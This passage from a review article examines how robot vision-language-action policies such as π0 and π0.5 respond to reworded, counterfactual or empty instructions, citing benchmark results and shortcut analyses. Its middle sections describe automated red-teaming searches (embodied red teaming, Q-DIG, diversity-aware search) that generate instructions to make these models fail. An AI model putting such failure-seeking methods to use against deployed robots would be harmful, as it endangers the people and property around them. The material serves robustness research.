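| π0 | "eggplant" to "purple eggplant", when it goes on a sponge | 8% to 69% |
| π0 | "eggplant" to "purple eggplant", in another task | −30 points |

Specific everyday names worked better than general words such as "can", "dish" or "drink". This was true even of "pepsi", a word missing from π0's robot training data. Naming an object's colour had less predictable effects. On SIMPLER, it helped with objects whose names were new to the policy and hurt with familiar ones, while on LIBERO it only hurt. The two eggplant results conflict, so a user couldn't learn a simple rule about when to mention the colour.

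Capitalizing "Pepsi" doesn't change its meaning, but it does change the tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. A policy will treat "Pepsi" and "pepsi" alike only if it has learned to in training. Watts and Cui take the 44-point gain as a sign that the sensitivity is at the level of tokens.

The trouble with "hot plate" may instead come from the dinner plate that is in the LIBERO-Goal scene along with the stove. A policy that matches single words could go for the dinner plate, but this is a guess, since the success rates don't show where the arm went.

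Familiar wording doesn't always work best. In one comparison, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time on "fire up the stove" and 6% on "turn on the stove". "Turn on the stove" is the standard instruction for one of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, and π0.5 averages about 97% on that suite, which would be impossible if it scored 6% on one task. The low score therefore probably comes from a different scene with a stove.

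### How far the swings can be trusted

Watts and Cui began with a large collection of reworded instructions and their success rates. They had a language model propose sets of phrases whose success rates might differ substantially, then tested each phrase in simulation. π0 made 72 attempts per phrase, three on each of 24 layouts. π0.5 made 50 attempts per phrase, one on each of 50 layouts. Each comparison used the same random seeds for both phrases, so that neither got easier conditions by luck.

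They kept a set if its best and worst phrases differed significantly on a two-proportion z test:

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{2\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}}$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two success rates, $\hat p$ is their average and $n$ is the number of rollouts per phrase. A difference is significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When success is around one half, the gap must be at least about 16 points for π0 and 20 for π0.5. π0's 19-point drop on "dish" is only slightly above that threshold if it comes from a single set of 72 rollouts, whereas a fall from 100% to 2% is far above it.

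A 5% significance test also gives false positives. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they say that about 21 would pass by chance alone. The real number is probably lower because they also required a gap of at least 18 points, which excludes the much smaller gaps that the z test alone would accept near 0% or 100%. The missing correction casts doubt mainly on the marginal swings and has little effect on the largest.

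On tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of the pairs showed a swing. On the other tasks 5% did, which could be due to chance. The language model had proposed pairs that looked likely to differ, so the 44% isn't the share of ordinary synonyms that cause trouble.

Watts and Cui also dropped eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 because the phrase that did worse was ambiguous in its scene. They dropped none for π0 for this reason. This left 15 sets over 13 tasks for π0.5 and 26 sets over 16 tasks for π0.

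### Searching for the best wording

If poor wording can make a robot fail at a task it is able to do, better wording should help it succeed. Watts and Cui searched for the best wording of the instruction for each of 12 SIMPLER tasks. In five tasks, every noun in the canonical instruction appears in the Bridge data used to fine-tune π0. In the other seven, at least one noun does not. With canonical instructions, π0 scored 21 points higher on the first five tasks than on the other seven.

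For each task, a VLM wrote 16 rewordings of the instruction, and the researchers tested π0 on each one. They gave the VLM the scores, had it write 16 more, and after a third round chose the phrase with the highest score. Each phrase took 36 rollouts, or about 1,700 for a single task. The highest score among 48 phrases is usually partly due to luck, so they retested each chosen phrase 12 times on each of 24 layouts. Six of those layouts had not been used in the selection, and the gain over the canonical instruction was the same on them.

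With the best phrases, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks fell from 21 points to 3. π0 could evidently make most of the movements the unfamiliar tasks needed, but the benchmark's wording had hidden this. Watts and Cui conclude that much of what looks like a failure to generalise is a problem of phrasing.

But they count a task as unfamiliar based on the words in its instruction. In every task, the same arm has to move one object to another place, mostly on the same table. When only a word is new, replacing it might well remove the difficulty, but this is weak evidence about tasks that need a new kind of movement.

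LIBERO is a harder test of the idea because its unfamiliar tasks were not used in fine-tuning. The best phrases raised π0.5's success rate from 97% to 99% on ten fine-tuned tasks and from 52% to 66% on 18 unfamiliar ones, narrowing the gap from 45 points to 33.

The search estimates how much better wording could help, but people can't try 48 versions of an instruction before giving it to a robot. Watts and Cui therefore went on to develop rules for rewriting instructions automatically.

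### Convoluted requests and narrow training data

Watts and Cui also had a VLM write convoluted requests. On the ten fine-tuned LIBERO tasks, these cut π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47%. On the 18 other tasks, the success rate was 52% with canonical instructions, 50% with natural rewordings and 48% with convoluted ones, and the differences were not statistically significant.

They suggest that the policy attends to language only where its training has taught it to. A policy that ignores the instruction would look perfectly robust on such a test. But π0.5 can't have ignored the instruction completely on the 18 tasks, because the best phrase gained 14 points. Some wordings must help and others hurt, and averaging over many phrases hides both effects.

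Robot training data give a policy few chances to learn that two phrases mean the same thing. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* that LIBERO has one instruction per task, however many demonstrations the task has. Bridge pairs each demonstration with one instruction, and DROID, another large collection, pairs each with at most three. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues audited the vocabulary, duplication and sentence structure of several widely used collections and found limited variety in their language.

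### Testing verbs and object names separately

Swings in performance from single edits show how much harm one word can do, but they come from a search for large effects. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested wording more systematically. It started with the ten instructions of LIBERO-Goal, the suite in which the opening scene gives no clue to the task, and varied how an instruction expresses the action, how it names the object, or both.

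There are ten ways to vary the action in an instruction. "Turn on the stove" can gain an adverb ("Carefully turn on the stove") or swap its verb for a synonym. Some synonyms work in almost any context, others only in some. The instruction can become a longer sentence, such as "Go to the stove and turn it on". It can also become an indirect request, such as "Could you turn on the stove?", the question "Is the stove heating up?" or the hint "The stove is still off".

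There are only three ways to vary the object. One adds a word, as in "gas stove", and the other two replace the name with a synonym such as "cooktop" or "range". With the 30 combinations, there are 43 types of paraphrase in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and checked the 4,092 sentences, about 100 for most types.

Kim and colleagues tested five models, two of them in two versions. One version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained only on LIBERO-Goal and the other on four LIBERO suites. In the second version of π0.5, the VLM was frozen during fine-tuning, so only the part that produces actions was trained. Each model attempted every paraphrase with five random seeds. The last two columns of the table separate paraphrases that keep the object's usual name from those that replace it.

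| Model | Original wording | All paraphrases | Object name kept | Object name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 89.4% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 80.2% | 46.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 66.2% | 29.1% |
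| π0.5, VLM frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 50.0% | 30.2% |

Every configuration's success rate fell by between 22 and 52 points. A high score on the original wording did not prevent a large drop, as VLA-Adapter started at 98.2% and lost more than half its success. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four suites instead of one made almost no difference, presumably because the extra tasks didn't introduce new names for the same objects.

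Replacing the object's name with a synonym lowered success by about 35 points on average across the seven configurations, while replacing the verb lowered it by 16 to 18. Rephrasing the order as a question or a hint lowered it by about 34, so saying "cooktop" for "stove" did about as much harm as hinting with "The stove is still off." With both changes together, average success fell to around 30%.

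Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons. LIBERO-Goal uses a single name for each object in all ten instructions, so a fine-tuned model has never had to recognize another. The verb is also often redundant, because there is little a robot can do with the stove in this suite except turn it on. The result may therefore not apply to settings where the robot might equally well lift, push or open the same object. The verb would carry more information there, and misunderstanding it would presumably cause more failures.

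The results from Watts and Cui agree on the importance of nouns, at least on LIBERO. Changing "dish" back to "plate" in natural requests raised π0.5's score by 24 points, while changing "grab" or "lift" to "pick up" raised it by just over two.

Fifteen people judged whether each of 205 randomly sampled paraphrases would lead to the same successful behaviour as the original instruction in the scene shown. A majority accepted 204 of them, and at least 12 of the 15 judges accepted 183. The judges disagreed mostly about sentences that replaced the order with a suggestion, a statement or an indirect request. Some of the models' worst scores therefore come from sentences that a few people wouldn't take as orders either. This doesn't explain the failures on object synonyms, which the judges seldom disputed.

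### Did the robot go to the wrong place or fumble the right task?

A robot can fail a rollout by reaching for the wrong object, or by reaching for the right one and dropping it. Kim and colleagues tried to distinguish these failures by comparing gripper paths. For each task, they averaged the paths from successful rollouts, which differ very little because the demonstrations for each LIBERO-Goal task all follow much the same route. They then measured how far each failed path strayed from that average.

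Their measure is dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two paths even if the robot moved along them at different speeds. They reduced each path to 50 points. If $a_i$ are the points of the failed path and $b_j$ those of the average successful one, the distance is

$$D=\frac{1}{L}\,\min_{w}\sum_{(i,j)\in w}\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert$$

where $w$ is a way of matching the points in order, with one point allowed to match several, and $L$ is the length of the sequence. A robot that pauses halfway along the correct path can have many of its points matched to the same place, so the pause adds little to $D$.

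The cut-off for each task was the largest distance found in any successful rollout. Failures within that distance were counted as poor execution, and failures beyond it as planning errors, meaning that the robot set out to do something else. Planning errors made up 80% to 96% of failures, depending on the configuration. This cut-off leans towards classifying failures as poor execution, and stricter cut-offs gave an even higher share of planning errors.

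Another comparison supports their reading. In π0.5, 2.4% of rollouts under paraphrasing failed while staying close to the correct path, and 2.4% of rollouts with the original wording failed in any way. These two rates are within one percentage point of each other for four of the seven configurations and within about three points for two more. The gap is larger only for π0.5 with a frozen VLM. Paraphrasing seems to leave the rate of clumsy execution roughly unchanged and add many failures in which the arm goes elsewhere.

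The distance is measured over the whole path, though, so it can't show when the robot went wrong. An arm that grasps the right bowl, drops it and then moves around until time runs out could also end up far from the average. Kim and colleagues say the failed runs leave the correct path at the start. That is probably true of most of them, but confirming it would require measuring the first few seconds separately.

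### Automated searches for instructions that fail

Kim and colleagues fixed their types of paraphrase in advance. Another line of work, which began with *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024), uses the robot's failures to guide the choice of wording. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail.

The method gives a VLM a picture of the scene and a bare label for the task, such as "turn_off_light". The VLM writes several batches of instructions without seeing the benchmark's wording, and the program keeps the most varied batch. The robot then tries each instruction. The VLM receives the ones the robot failed as examples and writes more like them in the next round.

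Karnik and colleagues mainly tested 3D-Diffuser, a policy much smaller than today's VLAs. Its success rate fell from about 90% to 53% on CALVIN, a benchmark with human-written instructions, and from 79% to 3% on RLBench, where templates generate the instructions. They think the policy learned to handle more phrasings from CALVIN's more varied wording. Instructions that made 3D-Diffuser fail also lowered the success rate of GR-1, a different policy, so the weaknesses the search found were not all specific to one model.

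Karnik and colleagues tested OpenVLA on a single SIMPLER task, picking up a Coke can. It succeeded in 76.0% of attempts with the benchmark's instruction and 30.8% with instructions from the VLM. The VLM wrote these instructions without using earlier failures as a guide, because its first attempt was already enough to make OpenVLA fail often. OpenVLA succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" and failed with "Move towards the table and use your arm to pick up the red can". Karnik and colleagues saw no pattern in which phrases worked. But they tested each instruction with only one layout, and OpenVLA also failed about a quarter of the time with the original wording, so a single failure is weak evidence that the phrasing caused it.

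The method does not reliably keep the task the same. For the CALVIN task of pushing a block into a drawer, "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" is among the instructions with the lowest success. A robot that followed it exactly would fail the test. Another failed instruction mentions grasping the can but not lifting it. A search that rewards failure will tend to favour flawed instructions like these unless something else removes them.

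Srikanth and colleagues tried to keep the search closer to what people say. Their program, Q-DIG, looks for one instruction in each of eight styles, including slang, rare vocabulary and needless step-by-step detail. It doesn't look for the instruction that fails most. If $p$ is the robot's success rate with instruction $c$, Q-DIG maximises

$$J(c)=p\,(1-p)$$

which is greatest when the robot succeeds half the time. An instruction that always fails may simply be nonsense, whereas one that works in half the attempts must be at least partly within the robot's abilities. When 40 people ranked instructions by how human they sounded, those from Q-DIG came first on average, ahead of both embodied red teaming and plain rewording.

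They then tested three fine-tuned models on LIBERO-Goal with four kinds of wording, running each instruction 50 times. GPT-4o produced the plain rewordings.

| Wording | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Plain rewording | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
| Embodied red teaming | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

Scores under Q-DIG are low partly because the method searches for phrases with 50% success, so even a good model will score well below 97% on them. The plain rewordings were not selected this way, and on those OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 lost only six or seven points. GR00T N1.6 lost 49, although it was the weakest of the three on the original instructions.

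The loss attributed to paraphrasing thus depends heavily on where the paraphrases come from. In a further test by Watts and Cui, π0.5 still succeeded 93.6% of the time on natural rewordings of ten LIBERO tasks it had been fine-tuned on. It scored 90.7% on the plain rewordings from GPT-4o, 71.4% on LIBERO-Para, 62.3% under embodied red teaming and 47% on convoluted requests. The tasks and test conditions differed, but that is unlikely to explain a range of more than 40 points in one model.

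Stronger searches reduce the success rate further. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) designed a search to avoid returning to the same few failures. It reduced the average success rate of π0 and OpenVLA from 93.33% to 5.85%. Such a result shows that a program can find many damaging instructions, but it doesn't estimate how often a user would come across one.

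Nearly all of these tests took place in simulation. Srikanth and colleagues also ran a small test on a real Kinova arm, using an OpenVLA-OFT model they had fine-tuned on real demonstrations. With the original instruction to push a Coke can, the arm succeeded in nine of ten attempts. With four instructions from Q-DIG, it succeeded in zero, eight, five and ten of ten attempts. In simulation, the same four instructions had led to four, seven, four and ten successes out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish eight successes from nine, but a drop from nine to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The two instructions that did worst in simulation also did worst on the real arm.

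### Everyday requests, typing errors and other languages

People may never give a robot convoluted or machine-searched instructions, so Watts and Cui collected wording from people. They showed acquaintances, aged 11 to 85, videos of a robot completing the 12 SIMPLER tasks and asked how they would request each one from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. The respondents never saw the canonical instructions. They supplied 363 different phrases, which the researchers used as written, including typing errors.

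| Source of the wording | π0's success |
|---|---|
| Canonical instructions | 36.1% |
| Natural rewordings by a VLM | 26.0% |
| Convoluted rewordings by a VLM | 24.5% |
| Requests written by people | 23.0% |

π0 did no better on people's own requests than on the convoluted ones, even though this version had been fine-tuned on reworded instructions and so should have been better prepared than most models. The 13-point loss is uncertain because the canonical score uses only one phrase per task, and the respondents were not a random sample. Even so, the survey is the most direct evidence here that ordinary speech can cause the failures that other researchers found with a language model's help.

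The survey doesn't give a separate success rate for phrases with typing errors. Kim and colleagues left spelling changes out of LIBERO-Para because they considered them too slight to be meaningful variation. But π0 gained 44 points when "Pepsi" became "pepsi", which suggests that a slight change in spelling can matter a good deal, at least for some words.

Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) added Greek to a vision-language-action (VLA) model and, according to Watts and Cui, found that training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

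## When the robot follows the scene instead of the instruction

A policy may look robust to rewording because it makes little use of the instruction, as π0.5's results on unfamiliar LIBERO tasks suggested. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *LIBERO-Plus* after rewriting LIBERO's instructions reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 97.1% to 81.5%. They considered whether the model generalised well across wordings, relied on a few keywords, or inferred the task from the image. Keywords seemed an unlikely explanation because some of the rewrites had replaced them. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on LIBERO-Object hardly changed.

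Researchers call this a vision shortcut, meaning that the robot has learned to infer the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. Such a robot still does the task when the instruction contains typos or synonyms, but it also does the same task when someone asks for a different object.

### How much an instruction can add to the image

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use a bound from information theory to explain why robot training data permit the shortcut. The conditional mutual information $I(i;a\mid o)$ is the amount that the instruction $i$ tells us about the action $a$ if we already have the image $o$. It is symmetric, so it also equals the amount that the action tells us about the instruction:

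$$I(i;a\mid o)=H(i\mid o)-H(i\mid a,o)\;\le\; H(i\mid o)$$

$H(i\mid o)$, the entropy of the instruction given the image, measures in bits how uncertain we are about the instruction after seeing the scene. $H(i\mid a,o)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we have also seen the action. It can't be negative, so the information the instruction adds about the action, $H(i\mid o) - H(i\mid a,o)$, can't exceed $H(i\mid o)$.

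For a single scene in which task $k$ has probability $p_k$ and each task has one wording, the uncertainty is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Suppose every demonstration in a certain kitchen puts the carrot on the plate. The only task has probability 1, and $\log_2 1=0$, so the uncertainty is 0 bits. The instruction adds no information, and a network that ignores it can match the demonstrations as well as one that uses it. If ten tasks are equally likely in the same kitchen, the sum is $-10\times 0.1\times\log_2 0.1=\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. A network that ignores the instruction then has to spread its predictions over ten behaviours, which raises its training loss. The instruction adds the full 3.32 bits only if the actions completely identify the task, and the first few centimetres of a movement may not be enough to do that.

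In LIBERO, the Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, while nearly every task in the Spatial, Object and Long suites has its own scene. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, calculated that knowing the scene leaves an average of 0.880 bits of uncertainty about the task across the four suites. LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks give 3.32 bits, which adds 0.83 to the four-suite average. One pair of tasks sharing a scene in the other suites would account for the rest.

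Guo and colleagues count tasks rather than sentences. If the carrot kitchen had seven equally common phrasings of its one task, uncertainty about the exact sentence would rise to 2.81 bits, but the robot would still make the same movement every time. Paraphrases in the training data may make a policy less sensitive to wording, but they can't by themselves make it need the instruction.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related imbalance in the training data. A demonstration with 200 frames supplies 200 image-action pairs but only one instruction, so the training images vary far more than the instructions.

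When the bound is zero, a model can still learn to rely on the instruction, so Lian and colleagues go too far in concluding that it can't learn any dependence on language beyond what the image already provides. The bound describes the demonstrations, not the network. In a scene with one task, the instruction identifies the task as reliably as the image does, so a network that relies on the instruction and makes little use of the layout can fit the data equally well. The training data don't determine which input the network learns to rely on.

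### Policies that run without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained one policy on images alone and another of the same design on images and instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, the image-only policy succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the one trained with instructions in 47.8%. They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took models trained with instructions and removed the instruction only during testing. With instructions, every model scored between 85% and 99% on every suite.

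| Suite | Lian's policy, with instructions | Lian's policy, trained without them | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed | π0, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |

Three of the four scores for LIBERO-Goal without language are almost exactly 10%, as expected for a policy that can't tell which of the ten tasks to perform. If it always performs the same one, it succeeds in a tenth of the rollouts, and choosing at random gives the same average. Fei and colleagues reported that a blank instruction seriously hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on LIBERO-Long. That conflicts with the 10.0% that Fang and colleagues reported for it on LIBERO-Goal, which is easier to believe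 because the ten Goal tasks share a scene.

π0's low scores don't prove that it understands instructions better than the others. A blank instruction is itself unfamiliar input, and some policies may simply behave erratically when they receive one.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated random sentence, and π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object and 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. When they replaced only the object names with random nouns, it completed the original task in 96.6% and 81.5% of rollouts. The remaining words must have been enough to identify most of the LIBERO-Goal tasks, so a policy can do well on that suite without knowing what the nouns refer to.

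Lian and colleagues also trained a vision-only policy on Bridge and Fractal, another collection of real-robot demonstrations. It reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with language, but succeeded in almost no SIMPLER rollouts. They treat this as their main evidence that shortcuts fit the training data and fail elsewhere. But the same design trained with language averaged 55.2% on SIMPLER, so it can't have been relying on the image alone. The experiment shows what happens when a policy has only the shortcut, but it is weaker evidence of how much an ordinary policy relies on it.

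The most quoted example comes from *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the arm followed nearly the same path to the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. These examples come from one task, and the paper gives no counts for them.

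### Asking for something else in the same scene

A robot that carries on with its usual task after receiving "xxx" hasn't disobeyed, because the instruction is meaningless. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that π0.5 could often find a newly named object, but also frequently grasped something when the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there. The model evidently has a habit of grasping but can still respond to language.

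A counterfactual instruction is a better test because it specifies a different task that is possible in the same scene. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" and changed the success check to match. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell almost to zero, and in the rollouts they examined, the arm still tended to reach for the original object. So at least on these tasks, the model tolerated rewording largely because it ignored the instruction.

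Zhou and colleagues also included changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO and reported that performance nearly collapsed on them. But Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found a fault in the benchmark's released code. The code took the instruction from a file name, so the policy received the original instruction but was scored on the new task, and would have failed even if it followed instructions perfectly. In the paraphrase tests, the same fault gave policies the original wording, which would make them look robust to paraphrasing. The maintainers have acknowledged the fault. Scores from the uncorrected code are not evidence that policies ignore instructions or that they handle paraphrases well.

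With the fault corrected, π0.5 succeeded in 11.0% of rollouts on the changed LIBERO-Object tasks. A scripted program that knew the exact position of every object solved 90 of 100, so the tasks were possible.

Fang and colleagues built a separate benchmark, LIBERO-CF, with 50 counterfactual tasks in LIBERO's scenes. Some ask for an object that had only been part of the background during training, and others ask for objects new to the policy. A policy may fail these tasks because the grasp is unfamiliar, so Fang and colleagues also recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object.

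| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the object from the scene's training task | Completed the requested task | Completed the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0.5 completed the wrong task more than four times as often as the right one, and difficult grasps can't explain this. Counting a touch as success is generous, since the gripper may brush against the requested object on its way to another, and in some rollouts it touched both.

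Fang and colleagues then removed the usual object from 15 of these scenes and gave the same instructions. Averaged over the three models, the rate of contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The models could evidently carry out many of these requests when the usual object was not there for the arm to reach for.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues found the same preference on real robots. In six scenes with several objects within reach, π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of trials and the requested object in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of trials, and two policies that also learn to predict future video did so in more than 96%.

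### The usual object or the remembered place?

These results suggest that the models act mainly on the scene and hardly use the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that some models do this, while others follow the instruction but move to the wrong place.

Suppose that in training the soup was always on the left when the instruction asked for soup, and the butter was always on the right when the instruction asked for butter. The robot then gets the same soup scene, but the instruction asks for butter, which in this scene is a background object near the back. If the robot follows the scene, it goes left to the soup. If it looks for the butter, it goes to the back. If it has memorised where the butter was in training, it goes right and closes its gripper on whatever is there. Zhang and colleagues call this last behaviour an instruction shortcut.

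They tested six models on five LIBERO-Object scenes of this kind and recorded which object was nearest when the gripper first closed.

| Model | Rollouts | Place of the scene's usual target | Place where the requested object stood in training | The requested object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
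| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

All six models would fail a counterfactual test, but for two reasons. The three π models changed their behaviour when the instruction changed, but almost never reached the right object.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 rollouts and never closed it on the object itself. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 rollouts and reached the requested object in 42.

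### Two sets of results for π0.5

On LIBERO-Object, Jiang, Cao and colleagues found that π0.5 usually reaches for the scene's original target, while Zhang and colleagues found that it usually goes to the requested object's old position. These findings may conflict partly because LIBERO-Object puts its target objects in only two positions during training, so many objects share a training position. Suppose soup is the original target, and soup and butter were both on the left in training. An arm that goes left when asked for butter then grasps the soup, which Jiang, Cao and colleagues would count as choosing the original target. Zhang and colleagues used pairs with different training positions, so the two habits lead to different objects in their test.

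Shared training places can't explain all the results. When the two objects have different training places, a policy that follows the instruction shortcut should often end up at a third object. But in the trials by Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 99.5% of π0.5's attempts were on either the original object or the requested one. The two teams' results may differ because they used differently trained copies of π0.5 or because they used different criteria for what counts as approaching an object. Scoring the same rollouts by both teams' criteria would help to show which explanation is right.

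The LIBERO-CF results lie between the two. When Fang and colleagues asked for other objects in LIBERO-Object scenes, OpenVLA-OFT touched the usual object in 99.6% of rollouts. π0.5 touched neither the usual object nor the requested one in at least 20% of rollouts, and π0 in at least 35%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' claim that the π models differ from OpenVLA-OFT, but π0.5 still went to the usual object most of the time.

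### Does language select a whole behaviour?

Chen, Hou and colleagues studied complete rollouts instead of the first grasp. They changed LIBERO tasks, and an annotator compared each of 381 π0.5 rollouts with the behaviour for the original task, the changed task and other training tasks. The robot repeated a familiar behaviour in 69% of rollouts, followed or nearly followed the change in 27%, and did nothing coherent in 4%. A second annotator checked 117 rollouts and agreed about 90% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar.

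The paper's best evidence that language selects the behaviour comes from LIBERO-Goal, where the scene can't favour any one task. In 44 of 120 rollouts with changed requests, π0.5 carried out a different training task that nobody had asked for. When several parts of the instruction changed at once, this happened in 21 of 30 rollouts. If π0.5 ignored language, changing the request should not make it switch tasks.

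Their tests on LIBERO-Object show that π0.5 also uses the camera while it carries out the behaviour:

- When they moved the requested object by 10 cm, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts.
- When they swapped the requested object with another, it went for the wrong object, in the usual place, in 25 of 30.
- When they swapped the objects and then moved the wrong one by 10 cm, it followed the wrong object to its new position in all nine rollouts.

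A robot that replayed fixed coordinates would have missed in the first and last of these tests. Chen, Hou and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects a memorised behaviour, which vision then adjusts.

This is compatible with a robot returning to an object's old place after the object has moved, because the distances were different. Zhang and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO-Goal and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved further. A 10 cm shift is therefore well within the range it can correct. Zhou and colleagues found that π0 failed completely at shifts beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 at shifts beyond about 0.4. They don't state the units, but if they are metres, the two sets of results agree well.

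The two teams also got similar results where their tests overlapped. After objects swapped places, Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded 16.6%, 33.2% and 45.2% of the time on the Object, Goal and Spatial suites, while Chen, Hou and colleagues found 18.2%, 34.2% and 46.6%.

Zhang and colleagues separated the influence of the scene from that of the instruction, but only in five scenes from one suite. Chen, Hou and colleagues cover four suites and whole movements. But when they swap objects without changing the instruction, either the scene or the instruction could send the arm to the original place, so the nine rollouts with the wrong object don't show which one did. The cause is also unclear in LIBERO-Long, where π0.5 kept to the original behaviour in 56 of 72 rollouts. It may have followed the scene or treated the altered instruction as the familiar one it most resembled. The researchers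 designed these changes to provoke failures, so the 69% doesn't estimate how often a user would see one.

Both sets of results fit a policy that uses the instruction to choose roughly where to go and the camera to correct the movement near its end. They don't show whether the policy has memorised a place or a whole path, because each training task has roughly one place and one path. However, measurements inside π0.5 suggest that it often locates the moved object and still sends the arm elsewhere.

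### When indifference to wording counts as robustness

Training scenes with many possible tasks should stop a policy from inferring the task from vision alone. Guo and colleagues tested this with scenes that average 3.782 bits of uncertainty about the task, more than four times LIBERO's figure. An empty instruction cut π0.5's average completion rate from 47.3% to 5.2%, so this training had made the policy depend on the instruction. But a policy trained this way can still learn a separate habit for each sentence without fully learning what the words refer to. On instructions about spatial relations, such as "to the left of", π0.5 chose the right target 99.1% of the time in familiar layouts and 45.5% after objects swapped positions. π0 fell from 98.2% to zero.

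Such a policy would handle many paraphrases well, because the robot does the right task as long as the new sentence resembles the right training instruction more than any other. If the sentence resembles another instruction more, the robot may do a different task. That could be why π0.5 failed on "hot plate", and why the arm took a different path in most LIBERO-Para failures. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

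Behaving the same when an instruction is reworded therefore counts as robustness only if the robot also changes its behaviour when the requested task changes. The corrected LIBERO-PRO results from Chen, Hou and colleagues show how large the gap between these two abilities can be. Each figure is π0.5's success rate over 500 rollouts.

| Suite | Original | Reworded instruction | Objects swapped | New task requested |
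|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

π0.5 handles reworded instructions best on LIBERO-Object, which is also where it is least likely to complete a newly requested task. The rewordings in this test must be fairly mild, because π0.5 did much worse on those in LIBERO-Para.

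Chen, Hou and colleagues saw the same pattern on a real UR5e arm. They trained a policy on 400 demonstrations in a single layout. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with reworded instructions, but in 4 of 20 after they swapped the objects.

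## Where the model loses the meaning of an instruction

When π0.5 succeeds with "stove" and fails with "hot plate", the network may not connect "hot plate" with the stove, or it may make the connection and still send the arm elsewhere. Success rates can't distinguish these cases because the robot fails in both. Researchers have therefore started to read and alter the numbers inside the networks while the robots run.

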